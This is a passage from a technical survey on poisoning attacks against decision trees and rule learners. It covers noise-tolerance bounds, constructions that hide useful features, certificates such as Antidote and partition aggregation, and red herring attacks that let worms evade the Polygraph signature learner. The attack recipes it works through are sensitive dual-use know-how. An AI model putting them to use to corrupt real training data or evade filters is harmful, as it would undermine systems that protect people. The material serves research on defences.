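The constant hidden in "of order $\varepsilon\gamma$" can make the noise rate that the theorem tolerates much smaller than $\varepsilon\gamma$ itself. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the product is 0.005, or 5 bad records in 1,000. Putting $\eta=0.005$ into the bound from the proof gives an error bound of $0.005+0.6+0.05=0.655$, which is worse than guessing. To keep the contribution of the noise to 5 percentage points, $\eta$ must be at most $0.05/121$, or about 4 records in 10,000, which gives an error bound of 10 per cent.

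The number of leaves is even less realistic. For the same values it is $e^{10{,}000}$, which has more than 4,000 digits. The finite-sample version of the theorem needs a training set that grows with the fourth power of the number of leaves, so no real dataset could be large enough.

Some of this size is unavoidable, since even without noise some functions require a tree of size on the order of $\exp(1/\gamma^2)$. But the bound is also loose. If every box has a perfect split, $\gamma$ is 1 and a greedy learner on clean data needs only two leaves, while for $\varepsilon=0.1$ the bound allows $e^{25}$, about 70 billion. The theorem is better evidence that error grows at most in proportion to $\eta/\gamma$ than that any particular tree is safe.

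### How noise can hide every useful feature

Blanc and colleagues also construct data on which slightly more noise makes every learner of this type fail, so the dependence on $\gamma$ is not just a weakness of the proof. A small version of their construction shows how the failure happens.

Suppose a label is positive if features 1 and 2 are both present or features 3 and 4 are both present. The training data contain each of the 16 combinations once, so 7 records are positive. Five of the eight records with feature 1 are positive, compared with two of the eight without it. The attacker injects three positive records that have none of the four features and three negative records that have all of them.

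| Feature 1 | Original records, positive/negative | After injection |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 5/3 | 5/6 |
| Absent | 2/6 | 5/6 |

Feature 1 now has no information gain, and by symmetry neither do the other three. A learner that requires positive gain stops at a single leaf and predicts negative for everything, which is wrong for 7 of the 16 original records.

The attacker's six records make up 27 per cent of the poisoned data. It takes less noise to hide weaker features. For example, when the label is positive if any of 22 groups of five features is complete, each feature has an advantage of only about 0.03. About 3 per cent noise cancels the advantage of all 110 features, and a tree with a single leaf is wrong about half the time.

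The construction for the general theorem adds many irrelevant features. Because every useful feature scores zero, the learner may split on all the irrelevant ones first, and the tree then needs exponentially many leaves in the number of features to reach error $\varepsilon$. Noise of order $\varepsilon\gamma\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is enough to cause this. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ the logarithm is about 3, so, ignoring constants, the attack needs only about three times the noise the learner provably tolerates. Earlier work had ruled out tolerance only for noise rates of order $\sqrt{\gamma}$, for constant $\varepsilon$.

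The construction relies on features having exactly equal gain and on the learner choosing badly among them. In the small example, if the learner happened to split on feature 1, feature 2 would then have positive gain among the records that have feature 1. Real samples rarely produce exact ties, but an irrelevant feature can show a small gain by chance, and with hundreds of irrelevant features, one may well score highest. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether a modified tree learner could avoid the lower bound, and whether random forests and XGBoost have similar guarantees.

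### A limit for every learner

A tree learner's tolerance should also be compared with the best that any algorithm could achieve. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, prove that no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ if the rate of malicious noise is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

or more. For an error of 5 per cent, the limit is 4.8 per cent noise.

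The result applies to any class containing two functions that both label one input positive, both label another negative, and disagree in opposite directions on two others. Decision trees meet this condition. For example, one tree can predict positive exactly when A = 1, and another exactly when B = 1. Both predict positive when both features are 1 and negative when both are 0. When only one feature is 1, only the tree that tests that feature predicts positive.

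In the proof, the adversary makes it impossible to tell whether feature A or feature B determines the label. Suppose A does, and 5 per cent of the true positives have B = 0. The learner receives 420 records labelled positive, and the adversary controls 20 of them, the limiting rate of 1 in 21. Of the 400 honest records, 380 have both features and 20 have A alone. The adversary supplies 20 with B alone. If B determines the label instead, the 20 honest records with one feature have B alone, and the adversary supplies 20 with A alone. The learner sees the same counts in both cases. The negative records match in the same way, so the learner can only guess which feature matters. A wrong guess misclassifies 5 per cent of the true positives and 5 per cent of the true negatives.

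The theorem holds however much computing time and data the learner has. It assumes that the learner must succeed on every distribution of inputs, including this awkward one, and must keep its error below $\varepsilon$ on each label separately. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that when the noise rate is $\Delta$ below the limit, a learner needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2+d/\Delta$ examples. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the concept class can label in every possible way.

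Kearns and Li also show that an unrestricted search tolerates any noise rate below $\varepsilon/4$, or 1.25 per cent in the example, if it finds the function with nearly the fewest disagreements with a large enough sample. The corresponding guarantee for greedy trees has the extra factor $\gamma$, and the lower bound shows that some such factor is necessary when the learner chooses one split at a time. Exhaustive search avoids this factor but is seldom practical. The tolerable rate also depends on the adversary's freedom, since some classes remain learnable at any rate below one half when records are mislabelled at random.

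Rule learners that use only positive examples can tolerate much less adversarial noise. For conjunctions over $n$ features, Kearns and Li put the limit below $\varepsilon/(n-1)$, which is 1 record in 2,000 for 101 features and an error of 5 per cent. To see why, suppose the true rule requires one feature, and each of the other 100 is missing from 1 genuine positive record in 2,000. An adversary who adds false positives without the required feature, at about the same rate, makes all 101 features look alike, so the learner can't tell which one to require. Kearns and Li also give an efficient algorithm that uses negative examples to tolerate more noise than the best positive-only algorithm.

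### Learners that decide locally

Jagielski and colleagues prove an impossibility result about attacks on a single group. They suppose that the inputs fall into $k$ non-overlapping groups and that the learner knows which group each input belongs to. A learner is "locally dependent" if it gives each group one label, based only on the training labels within that group. They name nearest-neighbour classifiers, mixture models and some linear models with very many parameters as examples, but not decision trees.

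For any training set of $n$ records divided into $k$ groups, an attacker can change the decision for some group by adding at most about $n/k$ records. The attacker finds the smallest group, which has at most $n/k$ records, and adds a copy of each record with the opposite label. The learner cannot distinguish the genuine labels from the false ones. The copies produce a tie, so the attacker may need one more record to change the decision.

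If the groups differ in size, the attack can require far fewer added records. With 1,000 records and five groups, $n/k$ is 200. If the smallest group is 1 per cent of the population, 20 added records are enough with a probability above 99 per cent, because the sample is very unlikely to contain more than 20 members of that group.

A tree whose splits are fixed in advance meets the definition exactly, with its boxes as the groups. The attack is then the leaf injection attack described earlier, aimed at the leaf with the fewest records.

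A greedy tree does not meet the definition, because labels anywhere in the data can move the boxes. This can help the attacker, as when two flips in one group changed the predictions for another. It can also make the attack fail. Suppose a region has 40 positive records and the attacker adds 41 negative ones with similar features. If the region has its own leaf, that leaf now predicts negative. But if a depth limit leaves the region in the same leaf as 100 other positive records, the leaf has 140 positive records and 41 negative ones, so it still predicts positive.

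Exact copies make the attack less dependent on the splits. Suppose the attacker adds two copies of every record in the region, both with the opposite label. No test can separate a record from its copies, since their features are identical. A leaf that contains only records from the region, with $a$ positive and $b$ negative originals, now has $a+2b$ positives and $b+2a$ negatives, which reverses its majority wherever its boundaries fall. A tree that keeps splitting until no test can separate the remaining records will therefore reverse its prediction at every location in the region where the original labels had a majority. Smaller trees may avoid this reversal by merging the region with its neighbours, but they would then also miss a real exception there.

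Jagielski and colleagues caution that real learners may not make decisions for whole groups. In their experiments on neural networks, accuracy did not fall to zero for any group, even when the attacker added twice as many records as the group contained. The theorem also covers only automatic defences. People checking a carefully labelled validation set could notice that a group's predictions had changed, if they knew which groups to examine.

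### Average error and error in one region

The tolerance theorem for trees limits the average error, while the impossibility result for local learners concerns the error in a single group, so the two do not conflict. If the average error is at most $\varepsilon$, the error in a group that makes up a share $w$ of the inputs can still be as high as $\varepsilon/w$, capped at 100 per cent.

| Region's share of inputs | Highest possible error in the region if the average is 5 per cent |
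|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 5 per cent or less | 100 per cent |

The proof for trees permits this concentration because it limits only the average of $\eta_\ell$ over the leaves, so the adversary can corrupt one leaf completely and leave the others alone. An attacker who controls 0.5 per cent of the records can relabel every record in a region of that size. If the tree gets the whole region wrong, its average error rises by only half a percentage point. With $\gamma=0.1$, the proof's upper bound on the error added by this amount of noise is 60 points.

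A better learner could not reliably reject the false labels either, because training data with a relabelled region look the same as data in which the region really is an exception. As in the proof by Kearns and Li, a learner that ignored the region would be right if the labels were false but wrong if the exception were real.

A strict enough bound on average error can still protect small regions, but it holds only when there is very little noise. To guarantee an error of at most 10 per cent in every region with 1 per cent of the inputs, the average error must be at most 0.1 per cent. With $\gamma=0.1$, the theorem for trees allows noise on the order of 1 record in 10,000, and the constants in its proof reduce this to less than 1 in 100,000.

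## Proving that a prediction survives poisoning

A certificate is a proof that a given prediction stays the same under every poisoning within a stated budget. A lender needs one to check whether a few poisoned records could have decided a particular loan application, because the lender can't tell this from a bound on average error. One way to get a certificate is to work out everything an ordinary tree learner could do on all the datasets the budget allows. Another is to train many classifiers on separate parts of the data and let them vote, so that each poisoned record affects only a few votes.

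### Working backwards from the data in hand

Antidote, the tool that Drews and colleagues built, takes the first approach. It assumes that an attacker contributed up to $n$ of the records in the training set $T$, and that nobody knows which. The clean data must then be one of the sets

$$\Delta_n(T)=\{T'\subseteq T : |T\setminus T'|\le n\},$$

that is, $T$ with at most $n$ records removed. A prediction is robust if the learner gives the input the same label on every one of these datasets.

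Retraining on each of these datasets is rarely possible. The 13-record example described earlier needs 92 trees for $n=2$. With 1,000 records and $n=10$, there are about $10^{23}$ datasets. For MNIST-1-7, a standard collection of 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens, there are about $10^{141}$ datasets for $n=50$.

This threat model assumes the training data may already be poisoned. A proof shows that removing the poisoned records would not change the prediction. It doesn't show that the prediction would survive adding $n$ records to a clean dataset, because new records can have any feature values and can lead the learner to choose splits it would not choose on any subset of the existing data. The model also excludes label flipping, since removing a mislabelled record doesn't restore its true label.

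### Training on every dataset at once

Antidote uses abstract interpretation, a software verification technique that runs a program on a compact description of many inputs at once. Each step produces a range that is certain to contain every real result. Antidote describes all the datasets in $\Delta_n(T)$ with the pair $\langle T,n\rangle$.

Suppose a lender grows a decision tree with one split from records of 20 loans, each with two binary features, A and B.

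| Feature | Present, repaid/defaulted | Absent, repaid/defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10/0 | 1/9 |
| B | 7/3 | 4/6 |

With $n=2$ there are 211 possible datasets. Antidote first computes a range for the share of each class in each group. Seven of the ten borrowers with B repaid, and removing up to two records would leave that share in the range [5/8, 7/8]. Antidote allows for two removals in every group because both bad records might be in the same one.

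Drews and colleagues then score each split by multiplying the Gini impurity of each group by its size and adding the results, so a lower score is better. On the original data, A scores 1.8 and B scores 9.0. Antidote replaces each number with the range of values it could take. Among the borrowers without A, the repaid share lies between 0 and 1/8 and the defaulted share between 7/8 and 1. The impurity is the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the two classes, which these ranges limit to 1/4. The group has at most ten records, so it contributes at most 2.5. The borrowers with A all repaid, so they contribute nothing. The score for A therefore lies between 0 and 2.5, and the score for B, calculated the same way, lies between 3.25 and 14.06.

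A's worst possible score is better than B's best, so the learner splits on A in all 211 datasets. When the ranges overlap, Antidote can't determine which split the learner would choose. It finds the split with the lowest upper limit on its score and keeps every split whose lower limit is no higher.

Antidote then follows only the branch that the input takes, without building the rest of the tree. An applicant who has A but not B lands in the branch with the ten borrowers who repaid, and removing two of them does not change the prediction. In general, the proof succeeds if the lowest possible share of one class exceeds the highest possible share of every other class. For a deeper tree, Antidote repeats the steps on the records in the branch, with a budget equal to the original budget or the number of records in the branch, whichever is smaller.

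The table shows what happens as the budget grows.

| Budget | Possible datasets | Score range for A | Score range for B | Splits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0 to 2.22 | 6.00 to 11.11 | A |
| 2 | 211 | 0 to 2.50 | 3.25 to 14.06 | A |
| 3 | 1,351 | 0 to 2.86 | 0.86 to 18.37 | A and B |

At a budget of 3, Antidote has to account for a tree that splits on B. That tree would put the applicant in the group with 4 repaid loans and 6 defaults, where removing 3 records can leave either class in the majority, so the proof fails.

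Yet the prediction is safe, because in the 1,351 real datasets the score for A never rises above 1.8 and the score for B never falls below 4.8. The ranges overlap only because the calculation allows all three removals in both groups at once and lets each quantity reach its extreme independently. Antidote is therefore sound but incomplete, which means that its proofs of robustness are always correct but it can't prove every robust prediction robust.

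Antidote loses more precision when several splits remain and send the input to different branches. The simpler version merges those branches into one set and enlarges the budget until it covers every case. In an example from Drews and colleagues, this turns nine records with a budget of 1 into the same nine records with a budget of 5. A second version keeps the branches separate, which proves that more predictions survive poisoning but takes more time and memory. Numeric features are also difficult because the learner puts its thresholds halfway between neighbouring values, and removing a record changes which values are neighbours. There can be about $(n+1)|T|$ thresholds, so Antidote groups them into ranges.

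### What Antidote proved

Drews and colleagues tested trees of depth 1 to 4 on five datasets. Three were small: one of 120 iris flowers, and two of 664 and 456 breast tumour records. The other two were greyscale and black-and-white versions of MNIST-1-7. For each test input, they kept doubling the budget until the proof failed, with a limit of one hour per attempt on a machine with 160 GB of memory.

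The results below are for 100 test images and a budget of 64 records, about half a per cent of the training data.

| Images and tree depth | Treatment of branches | Predictions proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white, depth 3 | Merged | 15 | 0.7 seconds |
| Black and white, depth 3 | Separate | 52 | 32 seconds |
| Greyscale, depth 2 | Either | 38 | About 800 seconds |

Both trees classified about 98 per cent of test images correctly. For one image of a seven, the proof covered the poisoning of 192 records, or 1.5 per cent of the data, and took 90 seconds. Checking this by retraining would have required about $10^{432}$ trees. Many predictions survive even when the tree behind them might change, which qualifies the general finding that trees are unstable.

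Tree depth is the main obstacle. With black-and-white images, a poisoning budget of 64 and separate branches, the average time rose from 0.3 seconds at depth 1 to 0.5, 32 and 933 seconds at depths 2, 3 and 4. On greyscale images, which allow many more thresholds, every attempt at depth 3 timed out, even when only about six images (0.05 per cent of the data) might have been poisoned.

A deeper tree is not always harder to certify. Antidote could prove little about the iris data at depth 1, because one leaf was evenly divided between two species and removing a single record could change its prediction. At depth 2, the learner could split that leaf, and the predictions became more stable.

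Antidote found no proof at depth 3 for 48 of the black-and-white images, but this is not evidence that an attack on them would succeed. Antidote fails when its ranges are too wide, it runs out of memory or it reaches the time limit, and none of these failures produces a poisoned dataset that changes the prediction.

### Flipped labels and missing records

*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extended Antidote to other changes in the data. It mainly addresses bias, such as wrong labels left in loan records by past discrimination, but its proofs don't depend on why the data are wrong. The user specifies how many labels may be false, how many records may be missing and how many may be fake. The user can also combine these changes or restrict them to one group, for example allowing false labels only for women whom an employer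 rated poorly.

The missing-records model covers every dataset made up of $T$ and up to $m$ more records with any features and labels. If a feature can take any real value, there are infinitely many such datasets, but the ranges still depend only on counts. The same proof also answers the question Antidote left open, because if $T$ is clean, it shows that the prediction would survive injecting any $m$ records, provided the learner chooses from a fixed list of candidate tests.

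The ranges differ for each kind of change. Suppose 7 of the 10 records in a group are positive and the budget is 2.

| Change | Lowest positive share | Highest positive share |
|---|---|---|
| Remove two records | 5/8 | 7/8 |
| Add two records | 7/12 | 9/12 |
| Flip two labels | 5/10 | 9/10 |

Flipping a label gives the widest range and is the only change that can produce a tie here. Meyer and colleagues explain that one flip is like removing a record and adding another with the opposite label.

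They tested the method on survey data about drug use, COMPAS (criminal records used to study predictions of reoffending), census data about income, and black-and-white MNIST-1-7. For each dataset, they used the smallest tree depth at which adding another level would improve accuracy by at most one percentage point. The table gives the percentage of test predictions that they proved robust when the stated share of the training data could be wrong.

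| Dataset and depth | Flips, 0.1% | Flips, 0.4% | Flips, 1% | Missing, 0.1% | Missing, 0.4% | Missing, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, depth 1 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| COMPAS, depth 1 | 71.5 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 81.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 |
| Census income, depth 2 | 72.9 | 34.8 | Out of memory | 86.9 | 60.9 | Out of memory |
| MNIST-1-7, depth 2 | 95 | 70 | 38 | 100 | 88 | 68 |

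COMPAS has the lowest rates in nearly every column. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to how poorly its best first split separates the classes. The normalised cost of that split, for which lower is better, was 0.45 for COMPAS, 0.35 for drug use and 0.30 for census income. A tree of depth 1 also has only two leaves, so many predictions can become unprovable at the same budget. This may explain the sudden fall for drug use, from 85.1 per cent with 0.7 per cent of labels in doubt to 7.1 per cent with 1 per cent in doubt.

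Predictions were again harder to prove robust with deeper trees. With 0.1 per cent of labels in doubt, the share of predictions proved robust on the drug use dataset was 94.5 per cent at depth 1, 83.8 per cent at depth 2 and 8.5 per cent at depth 3. The proof allows for all the doubtful labels being in whichever branch the input follows, so 0.1 per cent of the whole dataset becomes 0.2 per cent of a branch that contains half the records.

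A proof for a single census prediction took 0.6 seconds when 0.1 per cent of the labels were in doubt. At 0.6 per cent it took 5,200 seconds and 60 GB of memory.

Certification rates also varied sharply between groups of people. With 0.4 per cent of COMPAS labels in doubt, Meyer and colleagues could prove half of the predictions for White women and none of those for Black people. The same first split was best for every group, but it separated the classes less well among Black people, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.41 for White women (lower is better). An average certification rate can therefore hide a group whose predictions have no guarantee.

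Researchers retrained COMPAS trees on 10,000 random sets of flipped labels to find out how many of the unproved predictions were vulnerable. Of 100 test predictions, 4 changed when 0.5 per cent of labels were flipped, and 32 changed when 3 per cent were flipped. At 0.5 per cent, the proofs covered 9.3 per cent of the test set, so nearly 87 per cent of predictions were neither proved safe nor shown to be vulnerable. Random flips are a weak attack, so the counts of 4 and 32 are only lower limits on the number of vulnerable predictions.

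A proof guarantees only that the prediction is stable. Meyer and colleagues warn that a certified prediction can be wrong on every possible dataset. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker changed more records than the user allowed for, or changed them in a way the user did not allow for.

### Limiting each record to one vote

Voting can be used to certify a prediction without analysing how a tree grows. In partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2021, the user divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each part and predicts the label with the most votes. An injected record enters only one part, so if the classifiers are trees, it can change only one tree's vote.

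Suppose 50 trees vote 33 to 17 for approving a loan. An attacker who controls one of the 33 votes can switch it, which leaves 32 to 18. After seven switches the vote is 26 to 24, so approval still wins. An eighth switch produces a tie at 25 to 25, and the outcome then depends on the tie rule. Seven injected records therefore cannot change the decision under any tie rule. For two classes with $a$ votes against $b$, the number that the certificate covers is

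$$\left\lfloor\frac{a-b-1}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

This calculation assumes that a single bad record in a tree's training data can make that tree predict anything. It therefore holds for any learning algorithm and any tree depth, and it takes almost no time once the trees are trained.

The part a record is assigned to must not depend on the other records. If the user cut a file into 50 consecutive blocks, inserting a record near the top would shift records across every later boundary and change many parts. A hash function avoids this by assigning each record to a part based only on its own contents. Training must also be reproducible, for example with a fixed random seed, or a vote might change without any attack.

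Deleting a record also affects one vote. Modifying its features can affect two, because the record may move from one part to another, so the 33 to 17 vote is safe against only three such modifications. Flipping a label affects one vote if the hash ignores the label, and up to two otherwise.

### Why an ordinary random forest gets no such guarantee

In bagging, the sampling method behind random forests, the trees learn from overlapping samples. Each tree usually draws as many records as the dataset contains, with replacement, so a given record appears in about 63 per cent of the samples. In the worst case, one bad record could control about 63 votes in a forest of 100 trees. The calculation therefore cannot guarantee that a prediction would survive even one bad record. The forest may still be robust in practice, and Calzavara and colleagues tested this with an attack designed for trees.

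Smaller samples reduce the overlap, but random sampling still puts some records into many more samples than others, and the attacker can target those records. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random choice with hashing, so that every record enters about the same small number of samples. If the samples together contain no more records than the dataset, each record enters at most one sample, which is partition aggregation. For more samples, the method divides the dataset again with a different hash function, and each record then enters one sample per division.

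They compared the two kinds of sampling on a bank's marketing data and on electricity data. Each dataset had about 35,000 training records and 10,000 test inputs. The table below shows how many test predictions are guaranteed to stay the same. The 20 classifiers each used 5 per cent of the training data, and a budget of 1 covers one added or deleted record.

| Dataset | Sampling | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 5 |
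|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Random | 4,449 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank | Hashed | 9,718 | 9,209 | 4,930 |
| Electricity | Random | 9,348 | 0 | 0 |
| Electricity | Hashed | 9,915 | 9,821 | 9,402 |

Chen and colleagues used a Bayes classifier for the bank data and a support vector machine for the electricity data, rather than trees. Trees could replace them without any change to the proof, but the results would depend on how often the trees agreed. Even without an attack, if small differences between the parts lead to different trees and different votes, the margins shrink and the certificates cover fewer bad records.

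Jia and colleagues proposed another bagging certificate in 2021. It is based on the vote of classifiers trained on all possible samples of a given size. There are far too many samples to train on them all, so the user trains hundreds of classifiers, estimates the vote and computes a confidence interval, as Chen and colleagues explain. The certificate therefore has a small probability of being wrong, whereas the one based on hashing is certain.

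### How many predictions can change together

A certificate for one prediction assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget on that input. An availability attack has to use the same poisoned data for all inputs, and a change that helps with one may not help with another.

Suppose trees 1, 2 and 3 vote on three loan applications, each approved by two votes to one. Trees 1 and 2 approve the first application, trees 2 and 3 the second, and trees 1 and 3 the third. An attacker who injects one record can control one tree, which is enough to reverse any one of these decisions. But if the attacker controls tree 1, the second application still has both its approval votes. Whichever tree the attacker chooses, the record can reverse at most two of the three decisions.

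Chen and colleagues compute this maximum for a whole test set by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables represent which classifiers the attacker controls. With hashed sampling on the bank data and a budget of 1, checking each prediction separately leaves 401 of the 10,000 open to change, while the joint calculation shows that at most 282 can change at once. At a budget of 5, the improvement is proportionally much smaller, from 5,314 to 5,070. The calculation took less than about 100 seconds for the bank and electricity data. The problem is NP-hard, so for larger problems they divide the test set into groups and add up the maximum for each, which is faster but less precise. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses the same fact to compute certified accuracy, noting that fewer partitions are affected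 when the same poison has to work against several inputs.

The joint calculation is useful against availability attacks. It offers no extra protection to someone whose application is the attacker's only target.

### The cost in clean accuracy

These certificates cover budgets that are small compared with the training data. On the bank data, the guarantee covers less than half of the predictions at a budget of five records, which is 0.014 per cent of the data. Splitting the data into more parts allows larger budgets but leaves each classifier with less data. Even a unanimous vote among $k$ trees is safe against no more than $(k-1)/2$ injected records. To match the budget of 64 records that Antidote handled on MNIST-1-7, the user would need at least 129 parts, with about 100 images in each.

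Training on so little data can lower accuracy before any attack. Chen and colleagues found that hashed and random sampling gave roughly the same accuracy, but this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy either form of bagging loses relative to a single classifier trained on all the data. The guarantee for the bank data is that at least 7,831 of the 10,000 predictions would stay correct with a budget of 1, and at least 3,881 with a budget of 5.

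Small groups are likely to suffer most. Suppose 50 of 5,000 records describe a genuine exception to the general pattern. A single tree with a minimum leaf size of five can give them their own leaf. If the user divides the data into 50 parts, each part contains about one of these records on average, so hardly any of the trees can learn the exception. All 50 trees may vote for the same wrong label, and that unanimous vote would receive the strongest possible certificate.

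A learner can also limit each record's influence through differential privacy, which usually involves adding random noise during training. Chen and colleagues object that this restricts the choice of training algorithm and often harms the resulting model.

### Tighter and exact certificates

The worst-case assumption about each vote is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a calculation of how many label flips each classifier can withstand, which varies between classifiers. This gave much stronger guarantees for very wide neural networks. When the individual networks were robust, dividing the data into a few large parts gave better guarantees than dividing it into many small ones. However, dividing the data did not always make full use of the underlying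 classifier's robustness.

The same reasoning would apply to trees. In the 33 to 17 vote, suppose the extended version of Antidote proved that each of the 33 approving trees could withstand one flipped label. Suppose also that the hash did not depend on labels. Changing one of those trees' votes would then take at least two flips, so 15 flips could change at most seven votes, and the certificate would cover 15 flips instead of 7. The user could also divide the data into fewer parts, which would help accuracy. However, larger budgets and deeper trees would make each tree harder to certify.

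Many predictions are neither proved safe nor shown to be vulnerable, and an exact method would settle them. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) achieve this for small neural networks by writing the attacker's changes, the training and the final prediction as one optimisation problem. Its solution is the worst possible poisoning, so it either proves the prediction safe or supplies an attack that works. Their formulation describes training by gradient steps, so a greedy tree learner would need a different one that represents the choice among splits. For the 20 loans in the earlier illustration, retraining on all 1,351 datasets would be an exact method, and it would prove safe the prediction that Antidote's ranges leave undecided.

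## Misleading rule learners with features that later disappear

The certificates described so far assume a small budget, but some attackers write all the positive training examples. For example, every copy of a worm, a program that spreads between computers over a network, comes from the worm's author. Newsome and colleagues showed that the author can mislead a rule learner even when every training example is labeled correctly.

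### Why correct labels are not enough

Polymorphic worms change their content with each copy to evade filters, but they must keep certain byte strings to exploit the flaw in the program they attack. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) builds rules from several such strings, and a network filter blocks any message that matches a rule.

Polygraph's conjunction learner produces a rule that requires every string found in all the worm samples, whether or not the worm needs it. In a red herring attack, the worm's author exploits this by adding a spurious feature to every copy and later removing it. Suppose a worm needs the strings u and v, and its author adds x. The learned rule is "u and v and x". It makes no errors on the training data or on any test data collected at the same time, but it misses every copy the author later releases without x.

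One worm sample without x is enough to remove x from the rule, so the attack only delays the learner from finding an accurate rule. The delay matters because the worm keeps spreading while the learner collects samples. Newsome and colleagues assume that the learner retrains on every sample it has collected. If it kept only the latest ten, the worm's author could reintroduce old red herrings, and the rule might never become accurate.

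### Red herrings at random

In the randomised attack, the author chooses $a$ spurious features and includes each one in each copy with probability $p$. A given feature occurs in all $s$ training samples with probability $p^s$, so the rule contains $ap^s$ spurious features on average. The rule catches a new copy only if the copy contains all of them. The expected miss rate, the share of worm copies that the rule fails to catch, is therefore

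$$F_s = 1-p^{\,ap^s}.$$

This formula replaces the number of spurious features in the rule with its average. The exact expectation is $1-(1-p^s(1-p))^a$, which is almost the same for the values below.

Raising $p$ puts more spurious features into the rule but also makes each new copy more likely to contain them. The miss rate is highest when $ap^s\ln p$ is lowest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

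$$ap^{s-1}(s\ln p+1)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=e^{-1/s}.$$

At this value $p^s$ is $1/e$, and the miss rate becomes

$$F_s = 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{a}{es}\right).$$

With 400 spurious features and 100 samples, the best $p$ is 0.990. The rule then contains about 147 spurious features and misses 77 per cent of new copies. With 1,000 samples, the best $p$ is 0.999. The rule still contains about 147 spurious features, but it misses only 14 per cent of new copies because each copy is much more likely to have them all.

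The author has to choose $p$ before knowing how many samples the learner will collect. The table gives the miss rates for 400 spurious features, calculated from the formula.

| $p$ | 10 samples | 100 samples | 500 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.995 | 85% | 70% | 15% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 33% | 30% | 22% | 14% |

A low $p$ gives almost complete evasion for a short time, and a high $p$ gives partial evasion for much longer. Newsome and colleagues tested the formula with a real exploit against the ATPhttpd web server. The exploit needed 800 bytes of padding to overflow a buffer, and they replaced the padding with 400 two-byte strings, so the red herrings did not make the worm any longer. They trained Polygraph's conjunction learner on the resulting copies and tested each rule on 1,000 new ones. The measured miss rates matched the predictions.

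### Dropping one feature at a time

In the dropped red herring attack, every copy at first contains all $a$ spurious features, so the rule requires all of them. Once the rule is in use, the attacker leaves out one feature, and the rule misses every new copy. Once the learner collects one of these copies, it removes that feature from its rule, and the attacker leaves out another. If the learner retrains after every sample, the miss rate is 100 per cent until it has collected $a$ samples, and zero afterwards.

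Unlike the randomised attack, this one requires the worm's author to find out when a new rule is in use. The author can drop a feature late with little harm to the attack, but dropping it too early wastes it. Slow retraining helps the author, because the learner can't tell that the next feature is spurious until the worm drops it. If producing and distributing a rule took one minute, 400 features would let the worm spread freely for at least 400 minutes. If the learner never retrained, dropping a single feature would defeat the rule permanently.

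### How far the worm spreads

Newsome and colleagues estimated the damage with a model of a worm that scans internet addresses at random. There are $N=2^{32}$ addresses, of which $V=1{,}000{,}000$ belong to vulnerable computers, and the learner monitors $L=1{,}000$. On average the worm makes $N/L$ scans, about 4.3 million, between one sample and the next. The expected number of infected computers after $s$ samples is

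$$I_s=I_{s-1}+(V-I_{s-1})\left[1-\left(1-\frac{F_{s-1}}{N}\right)^{N/L}\right].$$

The term in square brackets is the chance that a given vulnerable computer becomes infected before the next sample. It is close to $F_{s-1}/L$, or 0.1 per cent when the rule misses everything. The infected share of vulnerable computers is therefore approximately

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{F_0+F_1+\dots+F_{s-1}}{L}\right).$$

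Without red herrings, Polygraph is assumed to need five samples to learn a correct rule, by which time the worm has infected 4,990 computers, about 0.5 per cent. The dropped red herring attack with 400 features raises this to 33 per cent, and the randomised attack with $p=0.999$ raises it to 30.5 per cent. Under the randomised attack, Polygraph's rules never miss more than about a third of worm samples, but the attack lasts long enough to do almost as much harm as 400 rounds of complete evasion. By the same approximation, the worm infects about 23 per cent with $p=0.995$ and 4 per cent with $p=0.900$.

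Most of the assumptions favour the defender. The learner recognises every worm that reaches a monitored address, and every filter receives the new rule instantly. The worm also wastes scans on computers it has already infected, whereas a coordinated worm could scan each address only once, starting with those least likely to be monitored.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of spurious features ($a$) to monitored addresses ($L$). Each missed sample lacks at least one string that the rule requires, and retraining removes that string. The learner can therefore miss at most $a$ of the samples it sees, which limits the expected infected share to about $1-e^{-a/L}$. With 10,000 monitored addresses instead of 1,000, the same attack would infect at most about 4 per cent. With 4,000 spurious features and 1,000 monitored addresses, the limit would be 98 per cent. *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based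 Signature Generation Schemes* (2019) later modelled a similar race, in which a defender learns step by step while an adversary tries to hijack a set number of machines.

### Several rules, or shorter ones

Polygraph can divide samples into clusters and learn a rule for each, but this doesn't stop red herrings. Suppose one cluster gives the rule "u and v and x1 and x2" and another gives "u and v and x2 and x3". Together, the two rules catch a copy only if it contains u, v, x2 and either x1 or x3. A single rule learned from both clusters would require only u, v and x2, so it would miss fewer copies.

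Shorter rules are more effective against this attack. Hamsa, a later worm-signature system, adds strings to a rule one at a time, starting with those that occur in the most worm samples and rarely in innocuous traffic. It stops once the rule raises few enough false alarms. With 400 spurious features, $p=0.995$ and 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5 per cent of new copies, compared with 70 per cent for Polygraph.

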